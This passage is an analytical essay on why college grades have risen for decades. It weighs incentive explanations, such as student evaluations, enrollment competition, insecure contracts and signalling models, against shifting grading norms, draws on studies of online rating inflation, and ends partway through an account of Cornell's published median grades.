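The reused science finals suggest that some instructors came to require less for the same grade, though no one had told them to. The simplest explanation is that instructors benefit from leniency. An instructor who turns a B-plus into an A-minus has a happier student, is less likely to face a complaint and perhaps gets a better evaluation. Most of the harm falls on other people, such as the employer who learns less from the transcript and the stronger student whose A-minus is now less rare. Colleges benefit too, since contented students stay enrolled and graduates with high grades compete well for jobs.

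On this view, instructors don't have to think the work has improved, or even approve of the grades they give. About half of the Harvard faculty surveyed by Claybaugh's office said they could not give students the grades they had earned, and the rest said they could do so only with difficulty; one said it took "strength of character".

A constant incentive would only inflate grades by a fixed amount. For incentives to explain decades of rising grades, they must have become stronger, or their effects must have built up.

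### Student evaluations

American colleges commonly ask students to rate their courses, and use the ratings in decisions about hiring, promotion and tenure. According to Washington Monthly, Rojstaczer attributes the second long rise in grades, which began in 1983, to colleges treating students as customers. Federal support was shifting from grants to loans, and many universities made evaluations mandatory.

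Harvard later made a similar change. Student volunteers used to hand out the evaluation forms, and faculty could opt out. In 2008 the faculty voted to make evaluation compulsory and have it run by the university's research office, which produces what Harvard calls Q scores. According to Claybaugh, teaching fellows and lecturers now fear that low scores will hurt their job prospects, and junior professors fear for their chances of tenure.

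An instructor can raise her ratings by teaching better or by grading more generously. Kotchen and Love (2004), in *Grades, Course Evaluations, and Academic Incentives*, point out that preparing better classes, unlike giving higher grades, takes time away from research. In their model, when a college puts more weight on evaluations, grades rise and teaching effort can even fall. More weight on research also raises grades and reduces teaching effort.

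All of this depends on whether higher grades lead to better ratings. Kotchen and Love cite a 1979 survey of the literature that found an average correlation of about 0.31 between the two. But good teaching could also explain the correlation, if students who learn more earn higher grades and give better ratings. Kotchen and Love doubt that this fully explains it, partly because the correlation also appears among students in the same class, who all had the same teacher. That argument isn't conclusive, since some students get more out of a teacher than others do. Kotchen and Love also cite a finding that students report less work in courses with higher grades, which is odd if the grades reflect more learning.

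Experiments provide stronger evidence. Kotchen and Love describe one from 1983 in which a professor taught two sections of the same course and graded one more leniently. Students in the lenient section rated him 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. The effect is sizable, but it comes from one professor and two sections.

The statistician Valen Johnson collected far more data at Duke, after a proposal to reform grading led the faculty to argue about how grades affect evaluations. *The DUET Experiment*, a chapter of his book, describes a 1998-99 online survey of students before and after they received their final grades. A student who answers twice is rating the same teaching, so a change in her rating is hard to attribute to the teacher.

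Johnson's analysis, as Kotchen and Love summarize it, accounted for each student's prior interest, how generously she usually rated courses, and the class average rating. If grades and ratings were linked only through good teaching, the class average rating should have reflected that teaching, and a student's own grade should have added almost nothing to the prediction of her rating. Instead, her relative grade was about half as important as the class average rating in predicting it. Students expecting an A had nearly twice the odds of rating a professor "good" or better as students expecting a B. For example, if 60 percent of students expecting a B gave such a rating, doubling the odds would mean that 75 percent of those expecting an A did.

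*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) examined student evaluations of professors using data on 10,534 students who attended the U.S. Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy assigns students to professors at random, so strong students can't seek out particular teachers. Everyone in introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and takes the same exams, and the professors share the grading, each grading one question for every student. The academy also requires later courses that build on calculus, so Carrell and West could see how each professor's students did afterwards.

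Carrell and West found that professors whose students scored higher in calculus got better evaluations, on all six questions they report, while those whose students did better in later courses got worse ones. The calculus professor who ranked last for later learning ranked sixth in student evaluations. The differences between professors were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised calculus scores by about 0.6 percent of the points in the course.

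The professors in this study had almost no way to be lenient, so it isn't good evidence that students reward lenient grading, though people sometimes cite it that way. It shows that students reward high scores even when those scores don't lead to lasting learning. One possible reason is that some professors taught narrowly to the exam, which they had seen in advance. This weakens the claim that good evaluations simply track good teaching, but the study can't show how much an instructor gains by raising grades. The Duke analysis and the older experiments are better evidence for that.

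### Competition for enrollment

Instructors also compete for students. Claybaugh explains that at Harvard a course with high enrollment guarantees teaching jobs for graduate students and can help a department get permission to hire. Erik Baker, a Harvard historian, told Washington Monthly that a reputation for strictness "can doom enrollment".

Students seem to respond to grades when they choose courses. Kotchen and Love cite a 1991 study of Williams College that used a statistical model to predict that 80 percent more students would take a second math course if introductory math courses had the same grade distribution as introductory English courses. Williams never tried matching the grades.

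One Harvard professor called grading there "a classic game theory problem", and a small example shows what the professor probably meant. A historian and a philosopher teach competing electives to a total of 60 students. If they grade alike, each gets 30 students. If only one is lenient, that one gets 40 and the other 20. Each student is worth one point to the instructor. Both dislike grading leniently, because their students study less and their A's mean less, so an instructor who does it loses 6 points. The historian's total comes first in each cell.

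| | Philosopher strict | Philosopher lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Historian strict | 30, 30 | 20, 34 |
| Historian lenient | 34, 20 | 24, 24 |

If the philosopher is strict, the historian gets 34 points by being lenient and 30 by being strict. If he is lenient, she gets 24 by being lenient and 20 by being strict. She does better by being lenient whatever he does, and the same is true for him. So both end up lenient with 24 points each, when both could have had 30 with the same number of students by being strict.

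Both instructors grade leniently because the 10 students that leniency attracts are worth more to them than the 6 points they lose by it. If they lost 12 points instead, both would grade strictly without needing any agreement. A college can therefore lead its instructors to grade leniently by tying more money or more jobs to enrollment, even if their views about grading stay the same. But the game produces only one fall in standards. Once both instructors are lenient, neither has a reason to change again, so this version can't explain why grades kept rising for forty years.

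### Insecure jobs and complaints

Instructors on short contracts have the most to lose from a bad evaluation. According to Washington Monthly, instructors without a path to tenure made up 55 percent of American college teachers in 1975, about two-thirds in 1995 and nearly 70 percent in 2015.

*Why Do We Inflate Grades?* (2021) compares temporary part-time instructors with permanent full-time lecturers at one university. The university had an unusual policy of drawing its permanent lecturers from its pool of temporary instructors, so both groups came from the same pool but worked under different contracts. The temporary instructors gave higher grades, with no discernible difference in how much students learned. Their grading also appeared to affect which courses students took later, an effect the abstract calls "nonnegligible".

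This is probably the most direct evidence that job insecurity makes instructors more lenient. But the temporary instructors' perceived teaching effectiveness was no different from the permanent instructors', which is a puzzle for the incentive view. If the temporary instructors gave higher grades to get better ratings, it doesn't seem to have worked. They may have been trying to avoid worse ratings, or mistaken about what students reward.

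Wake Forest University's *New study looks at gender, teaching contracts and grade inflation* describes research by the economists Amanda Griffith and Veronica Sovero at a large public university. Women on temporary contracts or still working towards tenure gave significantly higher grades than tenured women. Women who gave higher grades were also more likely to keep their jobs. We would expect this association if lenient grading helped them keep their jobs, although better teachers might both keep their jobs and have students who earn higher grades.

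Even so, the spread of temporary contracts can't directly account for much of the national rise. If temporary instructors grade 0.3 points higher than permanent ones, increasing their share from 55 to 70 percent would raise the average by less than 0.05 points, a small fraction of the rise since the mid-1980s. The timing also fits poorly, because much of the growth in temporary teaching came before 1995, and grades were flat for the first part of that period. Temporary contracts could explain more of the rise only if temporary instructors also affected their permanent colleagues' grading, for instance by competing with them for students.

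Complaints give even secure instructors a reason to be lenient. Franz (2007), in *Grade Inflation under the Threat of Students’ Nuisance*, models a student who can either study or pester the professor for a better grade. Pestering becomes more attractive when the professor is lenient, studying is hard or complaining is easy. The professor may raise the grade just to avoid the argument, so the threat can work even if no one complains. A professor writing in The New Republic says that faculty with secure jobs also expect complaints and spend significant time justifying their grades.

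Time matters more to instructors who are paid by the hour. A doctoral student in mathematics told Washington Monthly that her university paid her for about seven hours of grading a week. She had over 30 students, and each assignment took at least half an hour to grade properly, or more than 15 hours in total. A low grade takes longer than a high one because the instructor has to explain it and may have to defend it. An overworked instructor could therefore drift towards high grades without thinking about her evaluations.

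In rare cases, student complaints lead to an instructor's dismissal. Maitland Jones Jr., a respected chemist who had retired from Princeton, was teaching organic chemistry at New York University on a temporary contract. The university dismissed him after students petitioned about his course. Hearing of even one such case can make other instructors more careful.

### Completion rates and the draft

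A college loses tuition when a student drops out. Washington Monthly cites a study of 185 private research universities in which only 22 spent more on educating students than they received in tuition, so most of them gain money when a student stays. Administrators who want to raise completion rates can improve advising and teaching or make courses easier to pass.

There is little evidence that incentives to graduate more students have led to easier grading. Denning and colleagues linked higher grades to higher graduation rates, but that doesn't show that a wish for more graduates raised the grades. Claybaugh comes closest to direct testimony. She says Harvard spent about a decade urging faculty to remember that some students arrive less prepared and that nearly all are under stress, and that many instructors, unsure how else to help, relaxed their requirements and raised grades. But she describes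 this as concern for students' welfare, and Harvard had little need for more graduates.

One explanation for the jump in grades in the 1960s is the Vietnam draft. Full-time male students were exempt, so a professor who failed a man might be sending him to war. Rojstaczer therefore calls the years from about 1964 to 1975 the Vietnam era of grade inflation. Washington Monthly's main evidence for this explanation is that grades stopped rising at about the same time the war ended.

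Others disagree about the cause. The Harvard sociologist David Riesman blamed "anti-elitist" professors who disliked ranking people. Harvey Mansfield, a political theorist at Harvard, argued in 1993 that professors had raised everyone's grades to avoid giving low ones to Black students admitted under affirmative action. Mansfield's explanation fits the timing badly, because grades stopped rising after 1975 even though affirmative action continued. Riesman's explanation is harder to test, because no one has a yearly measure of professors' anti-elitism.

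The draft account also has problems. A man needed only to pass to keep his exemption, so the account explains a fall in D's and F's better than a rise in A's. The draft gave professors no reason to be generous to women. It may well have pushed grades up, but something else kept them there after it ended. Professors could then have gone back to their old standards, but the share of A's dipped only slightly between 1975 and 1982.

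### What employers can't see

*A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2005; published in a journal in 2007) shows that a college can be tempted to inflate grades even when employers understand what it is doing. Employers can see how many A's a college gives but not how many students deserved them, so they can't tell a strong class from lenient grading. If they could, they would discount the undeserved A's, and the college would gain nothing by inflating.

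Suppose a college has 100 graduates a year. In a strong year 60 are good, in a weak year 30 are, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. The college knows which kind of year it is, and gives either 60 A's or 30. A good graduate produces work worth $90,000 and a mediocre one $30,000, and employers pay each graduate what they expect that graduate to produce. The college wants its graduates to be well paid, but values a dollar paid to a good graduate as much as five paid to a mediocre one, perhaps because star alumni bring in donations and prestige.

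If employers trusted the college completely, it could give 60 A's in a weak year and raise the pay of 30 mediocre graduates by $60,000 each, at no cost to anyone else. It would do this every time, so employers would stop trusting it. But if it inflated grades in every weak year, employers would pay A graduates only $75,000. The 30 good graduates would then lose $15,000 each. Since the college counts their losses five times over, it would be better off grading honestly.

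The college ends up inflating in half of its weak years. In a typical four years, employers see 60 A's in three of them. Two of those are strong years, when an A graduate is worth $90,000, and one is a weak year with inflated grades, when the average A graduate is worth $60,000, so employers pay each A graduate $80,000. Inflating in a weak year now costs 30 good graduates $10,000 each, which the college counts as $1.5 million, and earns 30 mediocre graduates an extra $50,000 each, which is also $1.5 million. The gain equals the loss, so the college has no reason to inflate more or less often.

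In general, the chance that a college inflates in a weak year is

p = π/(1 − π) × φ(strong)/φ(weak) × 1/(R − 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Here π is the chance of a strong year, φ is the share of good students in each kind of year, and R is the extra weight on good students. In the example this is 1 × 2 × 1/4, or one half. A college with more strong years inflates more often, because its claim to have excellent students is more believable. Chan and colleagues suggest that this could be why elite colleges attract so many accusations of inflation.

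Employers in this model are right on average, and the college is worse off than if it could prove that it grades honestly. Its good graduates earn $10,000 less in strong years, and in weak years the college does no better than it would by grading honestly. The same problem arises in the two-instructor game, but here the college has no competitors.

If two colleges tend to have strong years together, inflation at one makes inflation at the other more likely. An employer who sees 60 A's at one college and 30 at the other will suspect the first of inflating, so an honest neighbor discourages inflation. Suppose the two colleges have the same kind of year 80 percent of the time, with everything else as before. By Chan and colleagues' equations, the first college inflates in about 17 percent of its weak years if its neighbor never does, 33 percent if its neighbor does so half the time, and 50 percent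 if its neighbor always does. In the last case, employers learn nothing from the neighbor's grades, so the first college inflates as often as it would if it were the only college.

One college's leniency encourages another's, although having a second college to compare with never makes things worse than having none. If colleges adjust to each other with a delay, a single change at one can set off a series of rises that looks like a trend, but the rises shrink and eventually stop.

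Yang and Yip (2003), in *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation*, also find that inflation is contagious, but for a different reason. Each university that helps its weak students by giving them good grades lowers the average quality of students with good grades, and ignores the harm this does to other universities.

Chan and colleagues say they are explaining why grades are too high, not why they have risen for decades. They suggest that the rise could come from a growing concern for students' job prospects relative to the consequences of getting caught exaggerating. Those consequences may also explain why science departments grade lower. An employer can more easily discover that a physics graduate with an A doesn't know the subject than that a sociology graduate with an A doesn't.

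The model's main weakness is a lack of evidence. *Dynamic Estimation of the Incentive Schemes and Signalling Costs of Grade Inflation* (2024), which builds on it, calls most of the research on the topic theoretical. The model answers the objection that employers would see through inflated grades, but it doesn't show that colleges inflate grades for the reason it describes. Most professors are probably not thinking about what recruiters will infer from the college's share of A's when they grade.

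### Harvard's evaluation scores

Harvard recently checked whether grades affect its course evaluations. Claybaugh reports that grades have "only a small predictive power" for Q scores and that workload has none. But faculty believe both determine their scores.

This seems to undercut the claim that leniency earns professors good evaluations, at least at Harvard. But believing the claim can raise grades just as much even if it is false. A junior professor who thinks she will be denied tenure for giving a B-plus will give an A-minus instead, and she will never find out whether the B-plus would have hurt her. If enough of her colleagues think the same way, grades rise even though students would have tolerated stricter grading.

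Harvard's finding might also understate the incentive. When three-fifths of all grades are A's, courses don't differ much in their average grades, so grading can't explain much of the difference in their Q scores. The instructors who would suffer most from strict grading have probably given it up already, and those who still grade strictly are mostly the ones it harms least. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence of what would happen to a typical instructor who suddenly started giving B's. The 1983 experiment tested that more directly, because the professor himself changed the grades.

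If instructors' belief that leniency benefits them is enough to raise grades, evidence about whether leniency actually benefits them can't count against the theory. One way to test it would be to tell a random half of instructors about the Q score analysis and see whether their grades fall. The timing of Harvard's grade increase only partly fits the theory. Claybaugh thinks the pressure grew after evaluation became compulsory, but grades began rising faster only in the late 2010s. Fear of evaluations might take time to spread, or something else might have caused the faster rise.

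### Why instructors don't give all A's

In his blog post *Grade inflation*, the statistician Andrew Gelman asks why instructors haven't already been giving all A's, given that "all the incentives go in that direction". He thinks this is the more interesting question, and that people who complain about grade inflation have overlooked it.

Professors and colleges with an incentive to raise grades may still stop short of giving everyone an A. In Kotchen and Love's model, a professor cares about her students' education as well as her ratings, and students study less when grades are higher. She stops raising grades when the next small improvement in her ratings is no longer worth the lost studying, which can happen well before everyone has an A. The college in the signalling model also holds back, because too many A's would hurt its best graduates.

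The two-instructor game has the same outcome if all A's becomes a third option. Suppose that going from lenient grading to all A's attracts another 10 students, but the instructor loses another 14 points to embarrassment and idle students. Lenient grading is then each instructor's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it. One of Gelman's readers similarly argues that professors have a reason to be more lenient than other professors, but not necessarily to give all A's.

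Another reader recalls an instructor at McMaster University in Canada who thought he had taught introductory psychology badly and gave everyone an A to apologize. Enrollment reportedly rose from about 200 to 2,000 the next year. The new instructors did not give all A's, and the year after that things were back to normal. The reader admits the story may have become exaggerated over 52 years, but it shows why an instructor might be tempted to give everyone an A and why a university wouldn't let it continue.

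These answers work, but they make it harder to explain why grades keep rising. If instructors stop where the benefits and drawbacks of leniency balance, grades should jump to that point and stay there until something changes. Evaluations did become compulsory and jobs less secure, but these changes were probably not large enough, or timed right, to produce a steady rise over forty years. The incentive view becomes much stronger if each round of leniency reduces the drawbacks of the next, because an instructor mostly faces them when she is more lenient than her colleagues, and their grades have gone up too.

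## The case that graders' sense of a normal grade shifted

An instructor who gives 40 percent A's looks lenient if her colleagues give 25 percent and strict if they give 60. Students and deans judge her grading against what other instructors give, and she probably does too.

On this view, graders learn what an A requires from the grades around them, so a small rise this year becomes the starting point for next year. This could happen through anchoring, in which a grader's estimate shifts towards a number she has recently seen. It could also happen through reluctance to be an outlier, if a grader knows what she thinks an essay deserves but doesn't want to be the only person giving B's. Or it could happen through generational replacement, in which individual graders keep the same standard for their whole careers, but their successors earned their own grades under a newer norm.

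Anchoring could affect a grader who never spoke to a colleague, while reluctance to stand out matters only if others can see the grades. Replacement of graders could shift the norm without either mechanism, but it takes decades.

### A small push that accumulates

An illustrative model shows why any of this would matter. Suppose that graders at a college partly follow a fixed standard and partly follow last year's grades:

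next year's A share = (1 − w) × fixed standard + w × last year's A share + push

The fixed standard is the share of A's they would give if they only followed the written description of an A. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much they rely on last year's grades instead. The push is whatever makes them slightly more generous each year, such as a wish to avoid complaints. Assume that students' work never changes, the standard is 24 percent, last year's share was also 24 percent, and the push is 1 percentage point. (The 24 percent is Harvard's share of A's in 2005, and the other numbers are invented.)

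| Weight on last year (w) | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25.9% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 28.1% | 30.5% | 32.8% | 34% |
| 1 | 25% | 29% | 34% | 44% | never, below 100% |

When w is 0.9, the share is 25 percent after one year. The next year, graders start from nine-tenths of 25 plus one-tenth of 24, which is 24.9, and the push raises the share to 25.9 percent. Each year's gain is nine-tenths of the one before, so the total gain approaches push/(1 − w), or 10 points. When w is 1, the fixed standard has no weight, so the share of A's rises by a point every year even if the college's guidelines still reserve the A for exceptional work.

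This solves a problem for the incentive view, which could explain a jump in grades more easily than a forty-year rise. A constant incentive raises grades only once if w is 0, but raises them every year if w is 1, because norms make the increases accumulate.

The model also suggests a possible answer to Gelman's question in *Grade inflation*, why instructors aren't already giving all A's. If the share of A's rises by one percentage point a year, it takes 76 years to go from 24 percent to 100. One of his readers suggested instead that a college has to grade strictly until it has secured its prestige, and can then relax. But the reader also noted that Harvard was prestigious long before letter grades became popular.

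The weight w can't be determined from Harvard's grades alone. If w were 0.9 and the push were constant, the rise in the second decade should have been about a third of the rise in the first. Harvard's share of A's rose by 16 percentage points in the first decade and 20 in the second. These figures fit a weight of 1 if the push grew from 1.6 points a year to 2.0, and fit a weight of 0.9 equally well if it grew from 2.5 points a year to 4.7. Choosing between the two weights would require measuring the push separately.

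### Anchoring in marking

Anchoring is a robust effect in psychology experiments. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study with 1,968 participants, tested what strengthens or weakens it. Participants relied more on the anchor when they had other demands on their attention. Incentives made little or no difference. People who felt they knew more about the subject were less affected. If these results carry over to grading, an overworked teaching assistant should be more susceptible to anchoring than a professor who has taught the course for 20 years.

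In *Are Moderators Moderate?*, Garry, McCool and O'Neill looked for anchoring in the marking of politics exams. A university can have a grade checked by a moderator, who sees the first marker's grade and decides whether to change it, or by a "double-blind" second marker, who grades the exam without knowing the first grade. In their experiment, the moderators' changes were smaller than the differences between two independent markers' grades. They take this as confirmation of anchoring, and suggest that double-blind marking is more reliable but costs more.

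The experiment is good evidence that seeing a grade affects what the next marker gives. But moderators might also make only small changes out of politeness to a colleague. They also saw a grade for the exam they were judging, while an instructor who anchors on last year's grades is using grades given to other students. A closer test would give two groups of markers the same essays and tell one group that 25 percent of last year's essays got A's and the other that 60 percent did.

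Markers also react to the quality of the work they have just read, which has the opposite effect. According to *Marking consistency over time*, a research page from the English exam board AQA, Spear found in 1997 that markers were harsher on weaker work after reading something good, and kinder to good work after reading something weak. This wouldn't raise grades by itself, but if a whole class got worse, each student's work would look better beside the rest, and grades could stay level while the standard fell.

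These effects also operate over a much shorter period than grade inflation, since the grader is swayed by the previous exam in a pile rather than by the past decade of grades. According to the AQA page, only a few studies have examined how consistent marking is over time. So there is direct evidence of anchoring in marking, but whether it moves a college's standard from year to year is still conjecture.

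### Reluctance to stand out

Achen and Courant (2009) describe how a norm could move in *What Are Grades Made Of?*. Grading "a little more softly than expected" makes students happy and has no downside for an instructor, so some instructors will do it. Their colleagues are then "under pressure to adjust to the new norms", and other departments follow to keep their enrollments and avoid grumbling. The University of Michigan's records for 25 departments fit this description. Between 1992 and 2008, grades rose by about 0.01 points a year, a rate at which a B would take about 30 years to become a B-plus. In introductory courses, they rose in every department except statistics and communication studies.

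Such a slow, widespread rise suggests a common cause, but Achen and Courant admit that their explanation is hard to verify or refute. Grades in introductory physics are more informative than the overall average. The average grade in lab sections rose from 3.05 to 3.55 in 13 years, nearly four times the university's usual rate, while the accompanying lecture courses still averaged only 2.82 at the end. Lab experiments often fail for reasons unrelated to a student's skill, so instructors tend to grade on whether the student completed the steps and kept good notes. They have to rely more on a sense of what students usually get than when they mark exams, where they can check the answers.

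Achen and Courant attribute the gap between labs and lectures to an incentive rather than a norm. They think low grades are more trouble to defend when there is no right answer to point to. Both explanations could be true, and both predict that grades will rise most where answers are hardest to check.

The two exceptions, statistics and communication studies, count against a very strong version of the norm view. Average grades in introductory statistics fell by 0.25 points, from the middle of the range at Michigan to nearly the bottom. Both departments were under pressure from high enrollment, and lower grades are one way to discourage students. A whole department could hardly have become so much stricter if instructors couldn't bear to be stricter than their colleagues elsewhere. Perhaps instructors care about the norm in their own department, and it is easier to become strict together.

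Some instructors may adjust their grading out of fairness. Achen and Courant spoke with a chemistry professor who had for decades kept to the standards of his own undergraduate days. He eventually noticed that new graduate students from other universities often had better grades than Michigan graduates who knew just as much. Although he hadn't changed his grading, it had begun to put his own students at a disadvantage.

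At Harvard, Claybaugh writes that "No one wants to be an outlier", and that instructors know people will judge how tough their grading is by comparing it with other courses. One instructor told her office that giving students the grades they had earned felt possible only after tenure. Students also have their own sense of what is normal. The class that entered in 2025 had a median high school GPA of 3.89, and one student said, "We are terrified of the A-". When nearly everyone is trying to protect a perfect record, a B does more damage than it would have in 2005, and it probably leads to a longer conversation in office hours. This testimony describes how strict grading feels, but it can't show how much grades would fall if people stopped worrying about standing out.

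*Information and Inflation* (Lehr, 2016) comes closer to an experiment on real grades. Occidental College, a selective liberal arts college, began telling instructors each semester what the average grades were across campus. Cornell had published its median grades, which students could use to find lenient courses, but Occidental's policy was aimed at instructors. Lehr compared transcripts from 2009 to 2014, before and after the change. Grades rose by 0.08 points more in courses where they had been below average than in courses where they had been above average. Instructors in the stricter courses gave more A's and fewer B's and C's. The pattern appeared at every course level and in every division except the sciences.

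The 0.08 is a gap between two groups, not a rise in the college's average. If strict courses went up by 0.04 and lenient ones came down by 0.04, the average wouldn't change. If only the strict courses moved and they made up half of the total, it would rise by 0.04. Conformity by itself pulls grades together, and it raises the average only if strict graders feel it more than lenient ones do or if something else is also pushing grades up.

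Some of the 0.08 might also have appeared without the policy, because courses that grade unusually low in one period tend to drift back towards the average in the next. The result also doesn't show what motivated instructors. An instructor who learns that her grades are low might anchor on the campus average, feel embarrassed, worry about losing students, or decide that she has been unfair. But the study is the best evidence that instructors respond to the grades other instructors give, because the college changed what they knew about one another's grading.

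### Satisfaction and leniency in online ratings

It is hard to find out what an instructor privately thought of an essay she gave an A-minus, but online marketplaces have better records of private opinions. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) shows that buyers' ratings of sellers rose over time in five marketplaces. It examines one in detail, a site where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and then rate them from one to five stars. The average rating there rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33 to 85 percent in six years.

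Ratings might have risen because the freelancers improved. To separate satisfaction from leniency, Filippas and colleagues needed a second measure of what employers thought, preferably one that inflated less than the stars, so they used the written comments that came with the ratings. They trained a statistical model on early comments to predict a comment's star rating, then applied it to later ones. If an employer in 2016 gave five stars with the sort of comment that had once come with four, the researchers counted the extra star as leniency.

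Between early 2006 and early 2016, the average rating rose by 0.90 stars, from 3.96 to 4.86. Judging by the comments, it should have risen only to 4.25. The other 0.61 stars, about 68 percent of the rise, came from lower standards. Filippas and colleagues repeated the calculation with a larger sample of comments from a later period, and also compared the ratings that accompanied identical sentences in 2008 and 2015. In the 2020 version of the paper, they report, for example, that employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

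| Method | Lower standards | Greater satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the earliest comments | 68% | 32% |
| Model trained on a larger, later sample | 57% | 43% |
| Identical sentences, 2008 and 2015 | 52% | 48% |

An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35 to 45 percent of the rise to lower standards. The share depends a good deal on the method, but lower standards account for a large part of the rise in every version. These estimates will be too low if comments have inflated too, with "great" replacing "good" for the same work.

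In 2013, the site also began asking employers for private feedback, which it promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. About 15 percent of employers gave clearly negative answers in private, while fewer than 4 percent gave three stars or less in public. Of those who said they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28 percent still gave at least four stars. From June 2014 to early 2015, private scores fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly.

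This counts against anchoring as the main explanation, at least on this site. If high ratings had changed what employers considered good work, their private scores should have drifted up as well. Instead, employers still recognized bad work and were willing to report it, but only in private. The Harvard instructors who said they couldn't give students the grades they had earned were in a similar position.

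In March 2015, the site announced that it would start showing freelancers' average private scores on their profiles. It updated each average only after five new scores, so freelancers couldn't easily tell who had given which score. The private scores began rising at once, but the comments barely became more positive. In Filippas and colleagues' preferred estimate, the gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the comments jumped by about 0.07 points on a ten-point scale, then grew by another 0.011 points a month. At that rate, the average score would reach the maximum in about seven years.

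Freelancers couldn't easily retaliate against an employer they couldn't identify, so the most likely explanation is that employers didn't want to hurt the freelancers' prospects. Scores also kept rising after the site's single policy change, whereas a simple incentive would have raised them once. The gradual increase looks more like the effect of pressure that builds over time, although employers may also have taken months to notice that their private scores had become public.

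Filippas and colleagues think ratings keep rising because a given score does more damage as other scores go up. Four stars is respectable when the average is 3.7 and alarming when it is 4.9. But the formal model in their 2019 working paper works in the opposite direction. Ratings in the model are only good or bad, and an employer hides a bad experience if

b ≤ c × Δw

Here b is the benefit the employer gets from telling the truth, Δw is the pay a freelancer loses from a bad rating, and c is the share of that loss the employer feels. When more employers hide bad experiences, a good rating means less, so the gap in pay between good and bad ratings shrinks.

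For example, suppose half of freelancers succeed at 90 percent of their jobs and the other half at 50 percent, and a successful job is worth $100. A bad rating reduces a freelancer's pay on the next job by $19 if all employers are honest, but only by $13 if nearly all of them hide bad experiences. Employers are therefore less tempted to hide bad experiences as hiding spreads, so ratings rise quickly at first, then slow down and stop. This pattern is closer to a w of 0.9 than a w of 1. The idea that ratings keep getting more damaging depends on a scale with several steps, like stars or letter grades, on which the line between good and bad can move.

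Ratings of films and other products don't show the same inflation, and some have fallen over time. People who review products can usually see earlier ratings too, so seeing high scores isn't enough to make scores rise. Scores seem to rise when the rater knows the person a low score would hurt. Instructors know their students, so grading is probably more like rating a freelancer than rating a film.

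### New graders and old norms

Generational replacement has the least evidence behind it, but its effect could be large enough to matter. If one professor in 30 retires each year, and each replacement grades 0.3 points higher than the person who left, the average rises by 0.01 points a year. That is the rate Achen and Courant found at Michigan, and about the rate for American colleges as a whole.

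Replacement can't keep grades rising forever, though. If every professor graded by the norms of her own student days, today's grades would be an average of past grades and could never exceed the highest of them. But replacement could spread the effect of an old jump over several decades. People who were students during the jump of the 1960s were becoming professors by around 1980, shortly before the second long rise began. This timing fits, but it is the only evidence for the idea. Testing it would require comparing older and younger instructors who taught the same courses in the same years.

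The theory requires graders like the Michigan chemist, who kept his undergraduate standards for decades. But professors are replaced too slowly to explain the sudden jumps. The share of A's in Harvard's philosophy courses once rose by 11 percentage points in a single year, when most of the professors presumably stayed the same. Graduate teaching fellows turn over quickly and earned their own grades recently, so replacement might work faster among them.

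New graders may also be stricter than the people they join. Claybaugh's new colleagues were surprised by how lenient Harvard's grading was, so they had evidently arrived with a tougher standard. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?* describes a similar pattern among reviewers in an online community, dividing their development into a Newcomer Phase, an Inflator Phase and a Veteran Phase. Newcomers who haven't yet absorbed the community's habits are less likely to inflate their ratings. If instructors are similar, they learn leniency on the job. Claybaugh doesn't report whether the new professors' grades rose after a few years at Harvard, which would be useful to check.

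### What happens when the push stops

The national rise in grades was interrupted, which makes it easier to test Achen and Courant's account. They thought it was hard to test partly because grades had been rising without interruption for so long. The A-share model predicts that if the push stops, grades will fall back towards the fixed standard when w is 0.9, losing about half of their gains in seven years, but will stay where they are when w is 1.

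Most of the 1960s jump in grades outlasted the Vietnam draft, or whatever else caused it. That fits a w close to 1, and it may be the best historical evidence that graders adopt recent grades as their new normal. But this inference assumes that the upward pressure on grades stopped. Weaker pressure from another source, such as student evaluations, could also have kept grades from falling.

More recent evidence, from the pandemic, is mixed. In Harvard's philosophy courses, the share of A's never fell back to its pre-pandemic level. But in England, the pandemic surge in unexplained first-class degrees disappeared within three years. If w were 0.9 and there were no further push, nearly three-quarters of the surge should have remained.

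One possible reason is that English universities had openly changed their rules for an emergency, so nobody had to treat the grades from those years as normal. In the anchoring experiments, too, numbers that carried less information about the right answer influenced people's answers less. English universities also answer to a regulator that publicly questions unexplained firsts. Its scrutiny may have pushed grades down, in which case the fall is weak evidence of what graders would have done on their own.

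## What happened when universities tried to lower grades

Several American universities have tried to slow or reverse the rise in grades, and their attempts are the closest thing to experiments on its causes. If incentives keep grades high, a rule that removes the reward for leniency should lower them, and they should rise again when the rule ends. If graders mostly follow the grades around them, lower grades should start to seem normal after a few years and continue after the rule ends. Occidental College only told instructors what grades their colleagues were giving. Other universities have informed students, limited course averages or restricted the number of A's.

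### Cornell's published medians

*Grade Information and Grade Inflation* (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2009) describes a policy Cornell's Faculty Senate adopted in April 1996 to publish each course's median grade online and on transcripts. The Senate reasoned that a B-minus in a course with a median of C-plus often reflects a stronger performance than a B-plus in a course with a median of A. If people reading transcripts could see the medians, students would have less to lose by taking strictly graded courses.

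Cornell put the median grades online in 1997, but The Cornell Daily Sun (2007) reported that they would first appear on transcripts for the class entering in 2008. For a decade, then, students could easily use the medians to find lenient courses, while employers saw only the student's own grades on a transcript.

*Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades* (Bar and Zussman, 2005), an earlier version of the research, compared enrollment before and after courses' median grades went online. It used more than 800,000 records of students taking courses in the College of Arts and Sciences between 1990 and 2004. Before publication, a course's past median had no detectable effect on its enrollment. Afterwards, courses with higher medians attracted more students. Visits to the website peaked just before and during registration, which suggests students were using it to choose courses. The most talented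 students were less drawn to lenient courses than their classmates were.

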